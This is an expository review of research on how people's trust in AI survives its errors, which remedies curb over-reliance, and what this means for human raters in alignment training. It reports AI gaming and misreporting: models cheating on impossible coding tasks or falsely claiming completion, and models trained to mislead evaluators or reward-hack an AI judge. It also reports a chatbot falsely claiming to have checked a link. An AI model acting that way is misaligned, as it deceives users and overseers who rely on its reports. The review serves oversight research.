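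Among the people with entomology training, those who saw the correct labels first gave higher trust ratings on average over the session. That result alone doesn't show bias. Suppose someone's trust equals the share of labels that have been right so far, and she reports it after every five photographs. Her eight ratings will average 0.80 if the correct labels come first and 0.17 if the wrong labels come first, although her final rating is 0.475 either way.

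People's final estimates of the classifier's accuracy are better evidence. By then, both groups had seen the same 40 labels, yet among trained people, those who saw the correct labels first thought the classifier was more accurate than those who saw the wrong ones first. A strong prior can't explain this, because the researchers randomly assigned the order, and someone who counts every label equally should reach the same estimate in either order. Someone who thought the classifier might be changing should have given more weight to recent labels, which would have led to higher estimates in the group that saw the wrong ones first.

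The early successes still only partly protected trust in the classifier. Of the 28 people with entomology training who saw the correct labels first, 21 said their trust had started high and then fallen. Early failures were harder to overcome, and of the 27 who saw the wrong labels first, only eight reported a slight rise in trust, while 11 said they didn't trust the classifier at all. One noticed that it had improved but thought its earlier errors "too scandalous" to forgive. People without entomology training overestimated the classifier whichever labels they saw first, probably because they missed many of its errors.

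Early successes can also make people less careful. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, gave 110 students a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and ingredients. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapples. The tool worked well for four of the rules and badly for four others. Students who started with the rules it handled well made more mistakes overall than those who started with its failures, though the effect was modest. Those who saw the failures first underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at.

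The students could watch the videos themselves, so they could have caught many of the tool's errors. Early successes may have led them to check less and so miss later errors rather than excuse them. A researcher could separate these explanations by pointing out every error as it happened. If the order of successes and errors still affected reliance, lack of checking could not be the whole reason.

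Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, found much smaller effects with 713 people. Participants had six seconds to accept or move a box that a supposed AI had drawn around a face in a blurred photograph. In the first experiment, the AI placed 60% of the boxes correctly overall for every participant, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for some, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed constant for the rest.

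The order of the AI's errors mattered mainly when it misplaced boxes on difficult photographs. Participants' final boxes then overlapped with the AI's by 19% if its errors had come early, compared with 24% if its accuracy had fallen or stayed constant. So early failures made people slightly more wary, but early successes didn't make them follow the AI's mistakes any more than an evenly mixed record did. All three groups rated their trust in the AI almost identically.

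In the second experiment, participants did two sessions, and the researchers told them that the AI had been updated in between. The AI's accuracy in the first session had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with it in the second. Resetting expectations after an update is reasonable, since the old record may no longer apply. But if people treat every new version as a fresh start, an AI company could easily escape a bad record by releasing an update.

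People can regain trust in an AI after a bad first impression without being told about an update. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 people search for houses in three sessions over a week, with the option of asking an AI for help. Only one of the 12 houses met all the requirements, and people could check the AI's suggestion by opening the house's details. First impressions had a strong influence, but when the AI was faulty in the first session and accurate in the later ones, trust recovered and even improved.

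The International AI Safety Report (2026) cites research showing that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. The results above support a more limited claim, since the effect was small when Pesenti and colleagues tested it with the largest sample. *No second chance to make trusting first impression, or is there?* (2021) describes a similar finding about trust between people, by researchers at the University of New Hampshire, that trusting someone early can benefit the relationship even after a later violation. However, people have reasons to forgive each other, such as loyalty, that may not apply to software.

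### Slow learning or a strong belief?

Someone who barely changes her mind after an AI makes an error may have a strong prior belief about the AI, or she may be giving the error too little weight. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguished these by asking people in advance how much an error would change their minds. Their 240 participants did ten questions in each of three tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. On each question, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer.

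Before each task, participants estimated the AI's chance of being right, and said what their estimate would become if its next answer was right or wrong. Suppose someone starts at 80% and says she would move to 84% after a right answer and 64% after a wrong one. Those numbers imply that her prior carries as much weight as four earlier answers, since (0.8 × 4 + 1)/5 = 0.84 and (0.8 × 4)/5 = 0.64. The researchers could then calculate how much each participant's estimate should change after each real answer, given the strength of their prior.

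On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as this calculation required. The person in the example would fall to about 72% after an error instead of 64%. A strong prior doesn't explain the gap, because the calculation already includes it. However, it is hard for people to guess how a future mistake would affect them, and random error in those guesses would make them look less responsive than they were.

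Slow learning doesn't favour the AI, because people learn slowly from its successes as well as its failures. They keep overrating an AI that is worse than they expected and underrating one that is better. To show that people shield an AI from its mistakes, an experiment would have to find that they respond more weakly to its failures than to its successes, after allowing for how much each should have changed their opinion of it.

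### Explaining an error away

Excuses differ from slow learning because a person can fully accept that the AI was wrong and still decide that the error is a poor guide to its next answer. The hallucination survey, in which 49% of respondents said their trust had not changed, is weaker evidence of such excuses than it seems, because only 68% said they had come across a made-up answer themselves, while 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure.

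The survey doesn't show how these groups overlap, so the share of people who had encountered a made-up answer and kept their trust could be from 25% (17/68) to 72% (49/68). Some people whose trust didn't change may have had little to begin with, and one respondent had been "very skeptical from the beginning". Most of the 192 respondents lived in Germany or Switzerland. They answered between December 2024 and January 2025, so they were describing older chatbots.

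Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) collected more detailed reactions in *Who's Sorry Now* by showing 162 people three scripted conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake. In one it gave the wrong time for a booking, in another it suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving, and in the third it invented a research citation. The table shows how often some explanations and reactions came up, with a dash where the researchers listed no figure.

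| Reaction | Wrong booking time | Stereotyped career advice | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error was minor | 18% | 40% | – |
| The user's input or behaviour was to blame | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| AI makes mistakes, and people should accept that | – | – | 20% |
| AI can learn or improve | 10% | – | 14% |
| The person would change how they use AI | 9% | – | 15% |

Few participants blamed the user, but they were judging a fictional user called Alice. They might have blamed themselves at a different rate, higher or lower, if the prompts had been their own. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the invented citation. Each kind of error appeared in only one conversation, so the difference may come from the particular examples.

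Users who blame their prompt for an AI's mistake are sometimes right. Suppose one in five of a user's questions is vague, and the AI correctly answers 90% of her clear questions but only 50% of her vague ones. Out of 100 questions, it will get 18 wrong on average, and 10 of those will be vague, so there is a 56% chance that any given error followed a vague question. But unless she starts writing clearer questions, she should still expect the AI to be right only 82% of the time. If she thinks her wording was the problem, she should expect better answers after she changes it, and should drop the excuse if the AI gets the clearer questions wrong just as often.

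Treating one error as a one-off is also reasonable when the AI has a long, good record. That excuse should become less convincing as errors accumulate, and to some extent it does. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, one confident error had no clear effect, but several in a row did. Someone who made excuses instead of revising their view of the AI would expect the same accuracy after the fifth error as after the first.

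People can also forgive a mistake without relying on the AI again. One participant in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues wrote, "I wouldn't be angry at the chatbot because it's one mistake", but added that they probably wouldn't use it again because they would expect another.

Some people excuse AI by pointing out that humans make mistakes too. A respondent in the hallucination survey remarked that ChatGPT "can make mistakes like a human", and another said that Google isn't always right either. This is a good argument if the alternatives are wrong about as often as the AI, but knowing that both make mistakes doesn't tell us how often each does. To test whether users are really comparing the two, a researcher could tell them how often a human expert gets the same questions wrong. Users who are making the comparison should rely on the AI less if they learn that the expert is almost never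 wrong, whereas those who only want an excuse should rely on it as much as before.

### Errors confined to one topic

The novelist Michael Crichton described another way a source's reputation can survive its mistakes, which he called the Gell-Mann amnesia effect. In a 2002 speech, he imagined an expert who finds a newspaper article about his own field full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes the same newspaper's coverage of foreign affairs. Crichton named the effect after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it. He contrasted the expert's trust in the newspaper with ordinary life, where people soon discount everything said by someone who keeps exaggerating or lying.

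Crichton was talking about newspapers and offered no data. A newspaper's science and foreign pages have different reporters, so mistakes in one may be weak evidence about the other. A chatbot uses the same model for both subjects, so an error in one gives more reason to doubt the other, although its accuracy can still vary a lot by topic.

Biswas and colleagues measured how far people's opinions of an AI carry over from one task to another. When someone's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task was 10 percentage points higher, their starting estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher. Under complete Gell-Mann amnesia, nothing would carry over. People therefore applied some of what they had learned about an AI in one task to the next, but most of it did not carry over.

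The researchers treat any carry-over as a mistake because the AI's accuracy was unrelated across the tasks, but participants could not have known that in advance. If accuracy varies equally widely on two tasks, and accuracy on one has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy on the other, a 10-point change on one should shift expectations on the other by 3 points. People with more experience of AI might have good reasons to carry over more or less than that.

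Respondents in the hallucination survey differed in how far they generalised from an error. Some said they always checked a chatbot's output, yet admitted relying on its summaries without checking them. Another respondent saw the survey's example of a made-up answer and immediately worried about all the texts they had asked ChatGPT to summarise.

It is reasonable to treat an AI's errors on one topic as limited to that topic if a person treats its successes the same way. To test whether people are making excuses, a researcher could give one group an AI that does unexpectedly well on its first task and another group an AI that does unexpectedly badly, then ask both groups how well they expect it to do on a new task. If good results raised expectations for the new task but equally informative bad results didn't lower them, people would be excusing the AI's errors.

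### Do apologies and corrections restore reliance?

The study by Ashktorab and colleagues shows which apologies people prefer, but not whether apologies restore reliance. For each of the chatbot's mistakes, participants compared pairs of apologies and picked the one they preferred. One kind of apology only said "I'm sorry", another explained the cause of the mistake, and the third acknowledged the harm it might have done. Overall, people preferred explanations, but they preferred the acknowledgment of harm for the stereotyped career advice and had no clear preference for the invented citation.

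Every apology came with a successful correction, and Alice always thanked the chatbot for it. No version offered a correction without an apology, so the study can't separate their effects. It also didn't test whether participants would follow the chatbot's next advice.

An appealing explanation can also be a reason for more caution. In the explanatory apology for the invented citation, the AI attributed the error to a process that generates text from patterns in training data without checking it. The same process produced the replacement citation, so a careful reader should have checked that one too. Of the people who rejected an explanation and gave a reason, 12% thought it made excuses or shifted the blame.

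Earlier experiments offer some evidence on behaviour. In the simulated office fire by Robinette and colleagues, a robot's apology during the emergency persuaded people to rely on it again. In the experiments summarised by OwnYourAI, however, an AI adviser lost much of its influence after an error, even though it apologised in most versions. People in the fire simulation made a single choice under time pressure and had little opportunity to compare the robot's record with its promises.

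Real conversations show that a chatbot can also give a false account of its own error. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) examines 24 conversations in which users noticed an error and challenged the chatbot about it over several messages. Some users corrected the chatbot, some tested it with questions they already knew the answer to, some asked whether it had made something up or deceived them, and others complained.

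In the conversation that gave the thesis its title, a user asked ChatGPT for a link to software for a laptop and kept getting wrong ones. When the user complained, ChatGPT apologised and suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", though it had never checked the link. A user who believed this would blame a change to the website rather than the chatbot, which had invented the address.

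Erdal argues that chatbots tend to mirror a user's framing of an error. Asking whether the chatbot lied may produce a confession, and treating the error as a technical fault may produce a technical explanation, but neither reply is reliable evidence of what went wrong. Goldman's test for second opinions applies here too. If a chatbot is just as likely to apologise when it was right as when it was wrong, the apology gives the user no information about its accuracy.

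Erdal chose conversations in which users continued after an error, so the conversations can't show how often people give up on a chatbot. They also end too soon to show whether an apology brought users back the next day. Researchers could test the effects of apologies and corrections directly by showing people the same error, followed by an apology, a correction, both or neither, and then recording whether they follow the chatbot's answer to a new question. A correction can reasonably restore some reliance if the chatbot found the right answer without help. But if an automatic apology restored reliance without a correction, new evidence about the chatbot's accuracy would not explain the change.

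## What makes people rely less on an AI after it errs?

People rely less on a faulty machine after they have dealt with its failures themselves, but they often become cautious only about the kind of failure they experienced. Researchers have also tried warning people about errors, changing how much effort it takes to accept an answer, and attaching a financial penalty to mistakes. Several of these remedies stop people from following some wrong answers. Some may also stop them from following right ones, so a drop in reliance doesn't by itself show that a remedy helped.

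### Meeting failures in training

In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested failure training with a simulated spacecraft (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). Software kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature steady. When a part broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The operators, 24 engineering students (one later excluded), could check the aid at any time by looking up tank levels and flow rates.

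The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. In training, it missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and an experimenter gave them feedback to make sure they noticed. It worked perfectly for the other half. In the main session, the aid handled 11 of the 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| What happened in the main session | Warned only | Warned, and met missed faults in training |
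|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone gave little protection, since most people who received only a warning overlooked the first fault the system missed. But after that single real failure, they did almost as well as the trained group. Training mainly let people learn from their first failure when nothing depended on it. Each percentage comes from only about ten people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

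The training didn't help with the wrong diagnosis because catching it takes a different habit. Operators catch a missed fault by looking at the readings when no alarm has sounded, but to catch a wrong diagnosis they have to compare it with the readings after an alarm. In quiet periods, the trained group looked up about 19 readings a minute and the other group 14, but both groups checked only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

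This was a reasonable lesson to draw from training in which every diagnosis had been right. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Distrust doesn't always stay limited to the function that failed, since other researchers found in 1996 that distrust of one function of a machine spreads to others. Still, a person who has been misled by a chatbot's invented citation may well start checking its citations but keep trusting its summaries.

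*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a larger test with 88 students and a similar simulation. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. It then gave everyone either five or 20 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one. Two of the 44 people who got the early wrong diagnosis followed the final one, compared with nine of the other 44.

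The early failure sharply reduced people's trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Its effect on checking didn't fade in the same way. Over the longer sessions, people who had met the failure checked 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and didn't take significantly longer. People can check a correct diagnosis and still accept it, so extra checking need not make them reject good advice.

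The protection against errors may not have lasted. After five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 people who had experienced the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 who hadn't. After 20 correct diagnoses, two people who had experienced the failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with three who hadn't. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but a difference of one person is very weak evidence that the training still worked.

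Checking the evidence didn't always help either. Five of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Getting people to open the evidence may therefore not make them examine it more carefully.

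### Warnings

Warnings are cheaper than training, but they work better for some tasks than others. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex mathematics. The warning made students significantly more likely to verify its summaries, but had no significant effect on how often they verified its mathematics. Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the time limit had kept them from checking.

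A general disclaimer may have even less effect. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 German adults a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Many people did not take in the notice, and 55% of participants failed a check on what they had read about the data sources, but excluding those who failed made no real difference to the results.

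The chatbot's answers about sunscreen were all correct, so people lost nothing by ignoring the notice. The experiment also measured opinions, which can differ from how people act on advice. Still, it makes sense that such notices have little effect. Someone who already expects one answer in ten to be wrong learns nothing from a reminder that chatbots make mistakes, and the reminder doesn't help her find the wrong answer.

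### Revealing how accurate the AI is

People learn more from an accuracy figure than from a warning. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five, and told only some participants its score.

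| AI's accuracy | Guesses switched, score hidden | Guesses switched, score shown | Change in participants' accuracy, score hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

Showing the score prevented the loss from the worst AI and preserved the gain from the best one. The small changes with the middle one could be chance. When the researchers hid the score, people expected each of the three AIs to be right about 60% of the time, so they switched at nearly the same rate for all of them. The score mattered only when it was lower than people expected.

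People still underused the best AI. Participants would have been right 60% of the time if they had submitted all of its guesses, but those who knew its score were right only 46% of the time. This may be partly because they were too sure of themselves, with an average confidence of about 60% in guesses that were right about 37% of the time.

The score that Bhattacharya and colleagues gave people covered exactly the five answers in front of them. Accuracy figures for real products would be less useful, because a company can usually report only how its AI did on other questions, which may be easier or harder than the user's. An overall figure also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. It can help a person decide whether to consult an AI, but she still has to judge each answer.

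### Changing how the answer appears

Some designers try to make people think about each AI answer before they accept it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of doing this on 400 people. Everyone answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and could revise their answer. The researchers arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be right half the time.

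One group saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with the words the model had generated with the lowest confidence highlighted in red. The last group saw the model's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, it counts any movement towards the advice.

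| Form of advice | Logic: followed right advice | Logic: followed wrong advice | Jars: moved towards helpful advice | Jars: moved towards unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the answer each significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. On the jars, leaving out the answer clearly made people less likely to follow helpful advice too. They may have decided that the last step of arithmetic wasn't worth the effort.

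The simple reminder did best. Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice, and on the logic questions the reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). No other design significantly improved the ratio on either task, and the reminder didn't improve it on the jars. The researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so the one significant improvement may be due to chance. They also doubt the improvement would last, because people learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

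None of the designs significantly improved people's final accuracy. One reason is that only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right. Someone who switches from one wrong answer to another has over-relied by the researchers' definition, but her score doesn't change.

Another problem with highlighting is that it marks words for which the model had several likely alternatives, and these aren't always the doubtful claims. A model can give "big" and "large" similar probabilities in a true sentence, yet give a false date a high probability. People who saw the advice with highlighting rated it less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without highlighting.

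Across all four groups, people's confidence on the logic questions rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice. People who feel surer after a bad decision have little reason to be more careful next time.

### Answering first

People who write down their own answer before seeing an AI's can at least tell when it disagrees with them. Bo and colleagues consider answering first a remedy in itself, because people who see the advice along with the question have less reason to think for themselves. But all 400 participants in their experiment answered first, so it can't show how much doing so helped.

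Committing to an answer first is not enough on its own to stop people from following wrong advice. Everyone who saw the plain advice had already committed to an answer of their own, yet 56% still switched to wrong advice on the logic questions.

Answering first could also make people cling to their own answers. People usually give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, and the game-show participants, who answered first, underused the best AI. A researcher could measure both effects by randomly assigning people to see the AI's advice before or after answering, then recording how often each group ended up with the AI's right answers and its wrong ones.

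### Tools for checking

A search engine or a button that shows sources makes checking easier, but people have to decide to use it. In the Penn State experiment with the health assistant, nearly half of those who had such a button clicked it. Yazan and colleagues had 199 people answer six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three, and used a browser extension to record which pages they opened. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing opinion of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

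Participants divided their checking effort poorly. Those who trusted chatbots let errors through, while some who always checked had wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Opening ordinary web pages didn't predict better accuracy. Participants earned £0.10 per question whether or not they got it right, so they had little reason to check carefully.

A tool can also make one kind of error easy to catch and leave others as hard to catch as before. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. Searching court records with these tools will quickly expose an invented case, but finding an argument that subtly hurts the client takes legal judgement.

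### Raising the cost of a mistake

Lawyers have had strong reasons to check AI's work since June 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two of them over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The news spread widely, and judges have punished many others since. Damien Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged.

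Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 12 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Of those cases, 1,492 were in the United States. Most of these involved people representing themselves, who may never have heard of the earlier scandals. But 587 involved lawyers: four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, 361 from 2026 to that date, and one apparently undated.

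Despite these numbers, publicity and penalties may have had some effect. Nobody knows how many court filings involve AI, so the share of those with invented cases could have fallen while the number rose. Lawyers use AI more than they did, and judges have learned what to look for. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin told Scientific American in 2026 that decisions had levelled off at around 350 to 400 a quarter. The database has since grown at least that fast, so there is no sign yet of a decline.

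Lawyers who repeat the mistake are better evidence, because they knew about the problem. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that one of his filings cited an invented case. He promised it wouldn't happen again and then, as one justice noted, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". Another lawyer received a sanction the same week for continuing to file invented material after a warning. Two examples can't show how common this is, but they show that neither a visible error nor the threat of punishment always stops a lawyer from repeating the mistake.

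The usual penalty may be too small or too unlikely to change habits. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among the 158 American entries in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay, and professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 that involved lawyers. If a lawyer thinks she has a 1% chance of filing an invented case and getting caught, a $3,000 penalty costs her $30 on average. The time she would spend looking up every citation is probably worth more to her than that. This estimate leaves out the harm to her reputation and to her client, such as when Feldman's client lost its case by default.

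Reading about AI failures may also prepare lawyers for only one kind of error. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. A lawyer who had learned from the headlines to look up every case she cited would not have caught the false testimony unless she also read the trial record.

### Less reliance and better reliance

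Whether a remedy helps depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 80 of them, the same rate as the steady adviser after one error when it disagrees with someone who is 60% confident. In the logic task, highlighting made people 14 percentage points less likely to follow right advice and 18 points less likely to follow wrong advice. With the same changes here, the person would get about 11 fewer questions right by rejecting right advice (0.14 × 80) and about four more right by rejecting wrong advice (0.18 × 20).

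If the AI were right in only 50 of the 100 disagreements, highlighting would make her lose seven right answers and gain nine. The losses and gains would be equal if the AI were right in about 56% of disagreements. Many experimenters set their AI to be wrong half the time, which makes a general cut in reliance look more useful than it would be with a more accurate AI.

A good remedy must keep people from following wrong answers without making them reject an equal number of right ones. If the AI is very accurate, the remedy must make them reject hardly any right answers. Payment combined with feedback did this in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Failure training might do it too, since it made operators check more. To find out, researchers would have to count how often trained operators reject a correct diagnosis as well as how often they follow a wrong one.

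## What follows for the people who judge AI outputs in alignment work?

People who approve wrong answers when rating an AI can make its next version more likely to give wrong answers. Alignment work, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, depends on such ratings to train and test models. In two experiments that resemble this rating work, judges accepted about six in ten of a model's wrong answers.

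### Where human judgement enters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known training method, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to train a second AI, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the main model on new questions, using the reward model to score each answer.

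People also grade a finished model's answers to assess it, and they approve or reject the work of AI agents, which carry out whole tasks such as writing and running a program. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement matters at every stage of this process. The weak points they list include biased judgement, limited attention and the difficulty of checking work that takes expertise to understand.

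The harm a lapse does depends on the job. A reward model averages over many ratings, so one mistake hardly affects it unless raters make the same mistake habitually. Graders who are habitually lenient make a finished model look better than it is. When someone approves an agent's work, the approval takes effect at once, so a single mistake can release faulty code.

AI agents do many things that reviewers need to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. On ordinary work, a reviewer may instead see hundreds of harmless actions for every harmful one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that people find it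 hard to stay attentive when reviewing so many harmless actions, and that they may be reviewing unfamiliar code.

### How a missed error becomes a training signal

Suppose a user asks for a study that supports a medical claim, and the model produces two answers. One reports that the model found no good study, and the other cites a study that doesn't exist. A rater who doesn't look it up prefers the second answer because it seems more helpful. After many such choices, the reward model gives higher scores to answers with a citation, real or not. Training the main model on those scores then leads it to invent more studies, because inventing a study is easier than finding one.

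Reward models usually turn two scores into a prediction with this formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer the invented citation 70% of the time, its best-fitting score is higher than the alternative's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The formula has no term for truth, so an error that raters don't penalise is scored in the same way as a good answer.

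Systematic leniency does more harm than random mistakes. Suppose two teams of raters each approve every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. The first team's mistakes are random, so any wrong answer has a 20% chance of approval. The second team rejects every wrong answer except those with invented citations, which make up a fifth of the wrong answers. If each approval gives a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets an average of 0.2 from the first team and a right one gets 1, so training still pushes the model towards right answers. But the second team gives an invented citation the same reward as a right answer. As the model produces more invented citations, the share of wrong answers that this team approves climbs from 20% towards 100%.

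Hiring more raters helps only with random, careless mistakes. If each rater independently approves a wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority vote of five will approve it about 6% of the time. But five raters who all miss invented citations will approve as many as one would. Scoring every answer too generously does little harm, because raising all the scores by the same amount doesn't change which answers score best.

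Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in 2023 that raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed that training on an imperfect reward made models better at persuading human evaluators of wrong answers. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, its answers became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On reading comprehension questions, evaluators often marked themselves unsure, because the training had not made the explanations convincing.

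In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) followed the whole process with an AI judge in place of people. One of Google's Gemini models was trained on competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller Gemini model decided whether each answer was right. The researchers knew the true answers but did not use them in training. As training went on, the judge approved more and more answers, while the share that were right peaked and then fell. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the average set the reward. Averaging removes much of a judge's random error, so the model was probably exploiting mistakes that the judge made consistently.

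AI judges can be lenient too. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, the three best judges made 60–65% of their mistakes by approving wrong answers.

### What is an approval worth?

The puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment followed 92.7% of a chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Suppose reviewers who accept right and wrong answers at the same rates check 10,000 answers, 10% of them wrong.

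| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Approved | 8,343 | 798 | 8.7% |
| Rejected | 657 | 202 | 23.5% |

Approved answers are almost as likely to be wrong as unreviewed ones. Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.16 (0.927/0.798, the approval rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones), which raises them from 9 to 1 to about 10.5 to 1. A rejection is more informative, but three-quarters of rejected answers are right.

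These rates come from lay participants solving puzzles, not from trained raters. The participants were using the chatbot for help rather than grading its answers, and its wrong answers were the ones people find most tempting.

Even a signal this weak could train a model if nothing else affected approval. About 55 right answers and 55 wrong ones would usually be enough to show that these reviewers approve right answers more often. But something besides correctness could affect approval more. If a confident tone raised approval by 15 percentage points, reviewers would approve a confident wrong answer 94.8% of the time and a plainly worded right one 92.7% of the time, so training would favour the wrong answer.

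### Evaluators who knew that the model could be wrong

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put people in a position close to a rater's. They told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it answered three-quarters of the questions correctly. Each question had two possible answers and came from a subject that most participants knew little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, or Lojban, an invented language.

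In the first of their two studies, 192 people recruited online answered one question from each subject, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about it, and answered again. Half of them first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. The researchers hoped that considering both sides would stop people from looking only for reasons to agree with the model.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to always accept its answer. Participants who read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

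But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than people who hadn't. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the second study didn't test the same kind of help.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly, and 72 of them avoided the error. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model switched to the right answer. In 12 others, participants learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up or apparently entered the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, about one in five of all 192, people overcame the error by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them.

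Telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference. But the bonus depended on whether another AI improved by copying their questioning, so this was a poor test of paying people to be right.

For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers and gave them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the chance that each possible answer was right, read an answer and argument from OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

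The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. The disadvantage disappeared among the remaining 39, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. The list may have misled people in the first group, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert somewhere useful.

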